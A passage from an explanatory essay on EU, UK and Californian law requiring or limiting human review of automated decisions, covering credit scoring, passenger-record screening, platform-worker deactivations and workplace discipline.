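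The ruling matters beyond credit because it shows that the person at the end of a process does not necessarily make the decision. Suppose a bank employee signs every refusal, and she rejects 990 of 1,000 applicants who score below the bank's preferred minimum. The score has then determined almost every outcome, even though she could have accepted any of the applicants. If she instead accepts 400 after looking at their income and savings, the score is only one of several factors. By this reasoning, the recommendations of ICE's detention software would look much more like decisions than the agency admitted, because New York officers allegedly almost always followed them.

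"Draws strongly" is a vague test. A high rate of agreement can mean that the employee follows the score blindly, or that the score is accurate and she reaches the same answer on her own. The bank could find out which by having her assess some files without seeing the score, as in the experiments on preliminary decisions. The Court did not require this, so regulators and courts have to judge from the bank's instructions and past practice.

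After the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency can still score applicants lawfully under one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Court left the German court to determine whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. In practice, applicants can now demand an explanation from the company that calculated their score.

On 27 February 2025, the Court clarified what that explanation must contain in an Austrian case (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. As Rijo explains, the company that made the assessment has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. A formula is not enough if the customer can't understand it. The Court suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the result could help, for example that the customer would have passed if she had lived at her address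 for two years instead of one.

If a credit agency considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two interests. It can't just withhold the information, as Uber did. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the missing information. However, applicants receive even a complete explanation only after they have been turned down.

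### Checking each match before acting on it

In June 2022, the Court of Justice required a human check at an earlier stage in a case on airline passengers, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). A Belgian human rights group had challenged the national law implementing an EU directive on passenger name records, which are the booking details that airlines hold, such as route, luggage and payment method. The directive requires every member state to run a passenger information unit, which compares the records with police databases and with criteria meant to reveal unknown terrorists or serious criminals. This system has its own legal rules outside Article 22.

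The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. A person at the unit must examine each match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it to the police. The authorities may not take any measure that harms a passenger based on the automated result alone. The passenger doesn't have to ask for the human review, and usually couldn't, because she wouldn't know that the software had picked her out until an officer stopped her at the gate.

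The Court had figures to support this requirement. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected the matches for at least five out of every six people the software had identified, whose names could otherwise have gone to the police.

Even well-designed software can produce such a high share of false matches. Suppose that a million passengers include 100 whom the police would have good reason to stop. A program detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everybody else, or about 500 people. Of the 590 matches, about 85 percent are then mistaken. The people sought are so rare that even a tiny error rate among innocent passengers produces more false matches than true ones.

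Checking before acting makes sense here because reviewers have to read 590 files out of a million, and the other passengers board without delay. This is selected review with the software's match as the selection rule, so nobody looks at the files of the 10 people the program missed.

The rejected matches are also some of the best evidence from a real system that reviewers can disagree with software. But the figure doesn't show how often reviewers were right. They may have cleared some dangerous people, and some of the passengers they referred may have been innocent. The Court added safeguards to reviewers' judgment by requiring the units to set clear and objective criteria for the check, look out for discrimination and keep records that others can examine. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give priority to the reviewer's result.

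The Court also restricted the software. The directive requires the units to assess passengers against "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention and review. The French Constitutional Council had set a similar limit in 2018, but only for decisions based solely on an algorithm. The Court of Justice applied its limit even though a person checks every match.

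The reason is that the reviewer has to understand the match to check it. If a program flags a passenger because of a pattern that it learned on its own and that can't be put into words, the reviewer has nothing specific to confirm or reject and can only judge whether the passenger looks suspicious. The Court thought that such opacity could make the individual check pointless and prevent passengers from challenging the result in court. A model that staff train once, examine and then leave unchanged does not alter its own criteria, so the ruling doesn't clearly forbid it. But if nobody can work out why it flagged someone, much of the Court's reasoning still applies.

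Human review in this system is limited because the reviewer works from records and does not speak to the passenger, whose explanation might quickly resolve the matter. Warning a suspected terrorist in advance would be unwise, so the Court relied on later safeguards instead. A passenger who goes to court should be able to learn enough about the criteria and the program to contest the result, and the judge should be able to examine them, with an exception for threats to national security.

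### The newer rules

Legislators have since written some rules that require a person to decide and others that make it easier for software to decide alone.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 | Take decisions to restrict, suspend or terminate an account |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | Intervene if the affected person asks |
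| EU proposal to reword Article 22 | Published in November 2025; the old wording still applied in October 2026 | Intervene on request, as under the existing exceptions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law since August 2024; in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the start of these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring | Oversee the system, with power to override it |
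| California's SB 947 | Signed on 30 September 2026; applies from 1 July 2027 | Corroborate the output before an employer acts on it |

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to the facts of the Uber case. Kaamel explains that under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Staff who oversee the software need the competence and authority to override it. Article 11 requires the company to give reasons and, if the worker asks for a review, to send a sufficiently detailed written reply within two weeks.

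This is stricter than Article 22 because the company can't avoid it by relying on a contract or the driver's consent. It also covers temporary suspensions, so a platform that now suspends suspected cheats automatically would need someone available to decide, perhaps at night. The directive does not by itself prevent a hurried employee from approving every suspension, and courts will probably have to ask, as in Amsterdam, whether the employee really decided. A directive works mainly through national law, so a driver's position depends on what his country has passed.

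Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rule. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make most significant automated decisions, but it must inform the person, let her give her view and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The old restriction remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act also adopts the regulators' test by defining a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

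For a British driver, the change can remove human review before a decision takes effect. A platform could use software to suspend him for low ratings, notify him, and have an employee review the case when he objects. Under the EU's rules, the platform would first have to show that an exception applied. The British approach suits decisions that a company can easily reverse, such as refusing a small purchase on credit. It is less suitable where each day of waiting costs the person income, because the law lets the company's decision stand in the meantime.

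The European Commission has proposed a smaller change in the same direction. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also state that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, which would remove the argument that automation is unnecessary when staff are available. In PPC Land's view, the Uber case would have looked different under such a text. That is plausible, but Uber would still have had to show that the decisions were necessary for its contracts and to give drivers human intervention and a way to contest the result.

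The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk category includes systems used in hiring, dismissal, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice faults, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The Act names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. Organisations that use the systems have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

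These duties make useful human review possible, but they generally don't require a person to decide each case. An exception is that when a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second person for police and border work. A second reviewer helps most when working independently. If each reviewer misses 40 percent of false matches, two independent reviewers will both miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), but if the second follows the first, the figure stays at 40 percent. The Act's duties apply only to AI systems, and a simple hand-written rule such as "suspend below 4.5" may not count as one. Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data.

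California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, gives the most specific description of what a reviewer should do. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone (SmarterArticles, 2026, *No Robo Bosses Act*). If they rely primarily on one, a person must first corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, the employee's work or witness interviews. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading.

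An older case from Amazon shows why the requirement for other evidence matters. In 2018, a lawyer for the company wrote that its system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that it did not dismiss people automatically and that supervisors could override the system. At one Baltimore warehouse, roughly 300 of about 2,500 full-time workers lost their jobs for inefficiency in just over a year. If the system recorded a worker as idle because her scanner had broken, a supervisor who looked only at the scanner data would have confirmed the result, but one who had to speak to a witness or look at the worker's other work might have found the fault.

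SmarterArticles doubts that the check will be independent in practice, since the employer still chooses the system, the thresholds and the figures that the reviewer sees. It cites the researcher Ben Wagner, who uses the term "quasi-automation" for otherwise automated processes in which people serve as rubber stamps. The objection is strongest if an employer accepts a manager's evaluation as corroboration even though the manager had the same productivity score on screen while writing it.

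The law's enforcement is also weak. Workers receive written notice only afterwards, because the bill's sponsor dropped an advance-notice requirement that had contributed to the 2025 veto of an earlier version. Workers can't sue under the law, so only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. The penalty is at most 500 dollars per violation. If each of Uber's 126 deactivations for low ratings had been a violation of such a law, the penalties would have totaled at most 63,000 dollars. A large employer could easily pay that and keep using the same software.
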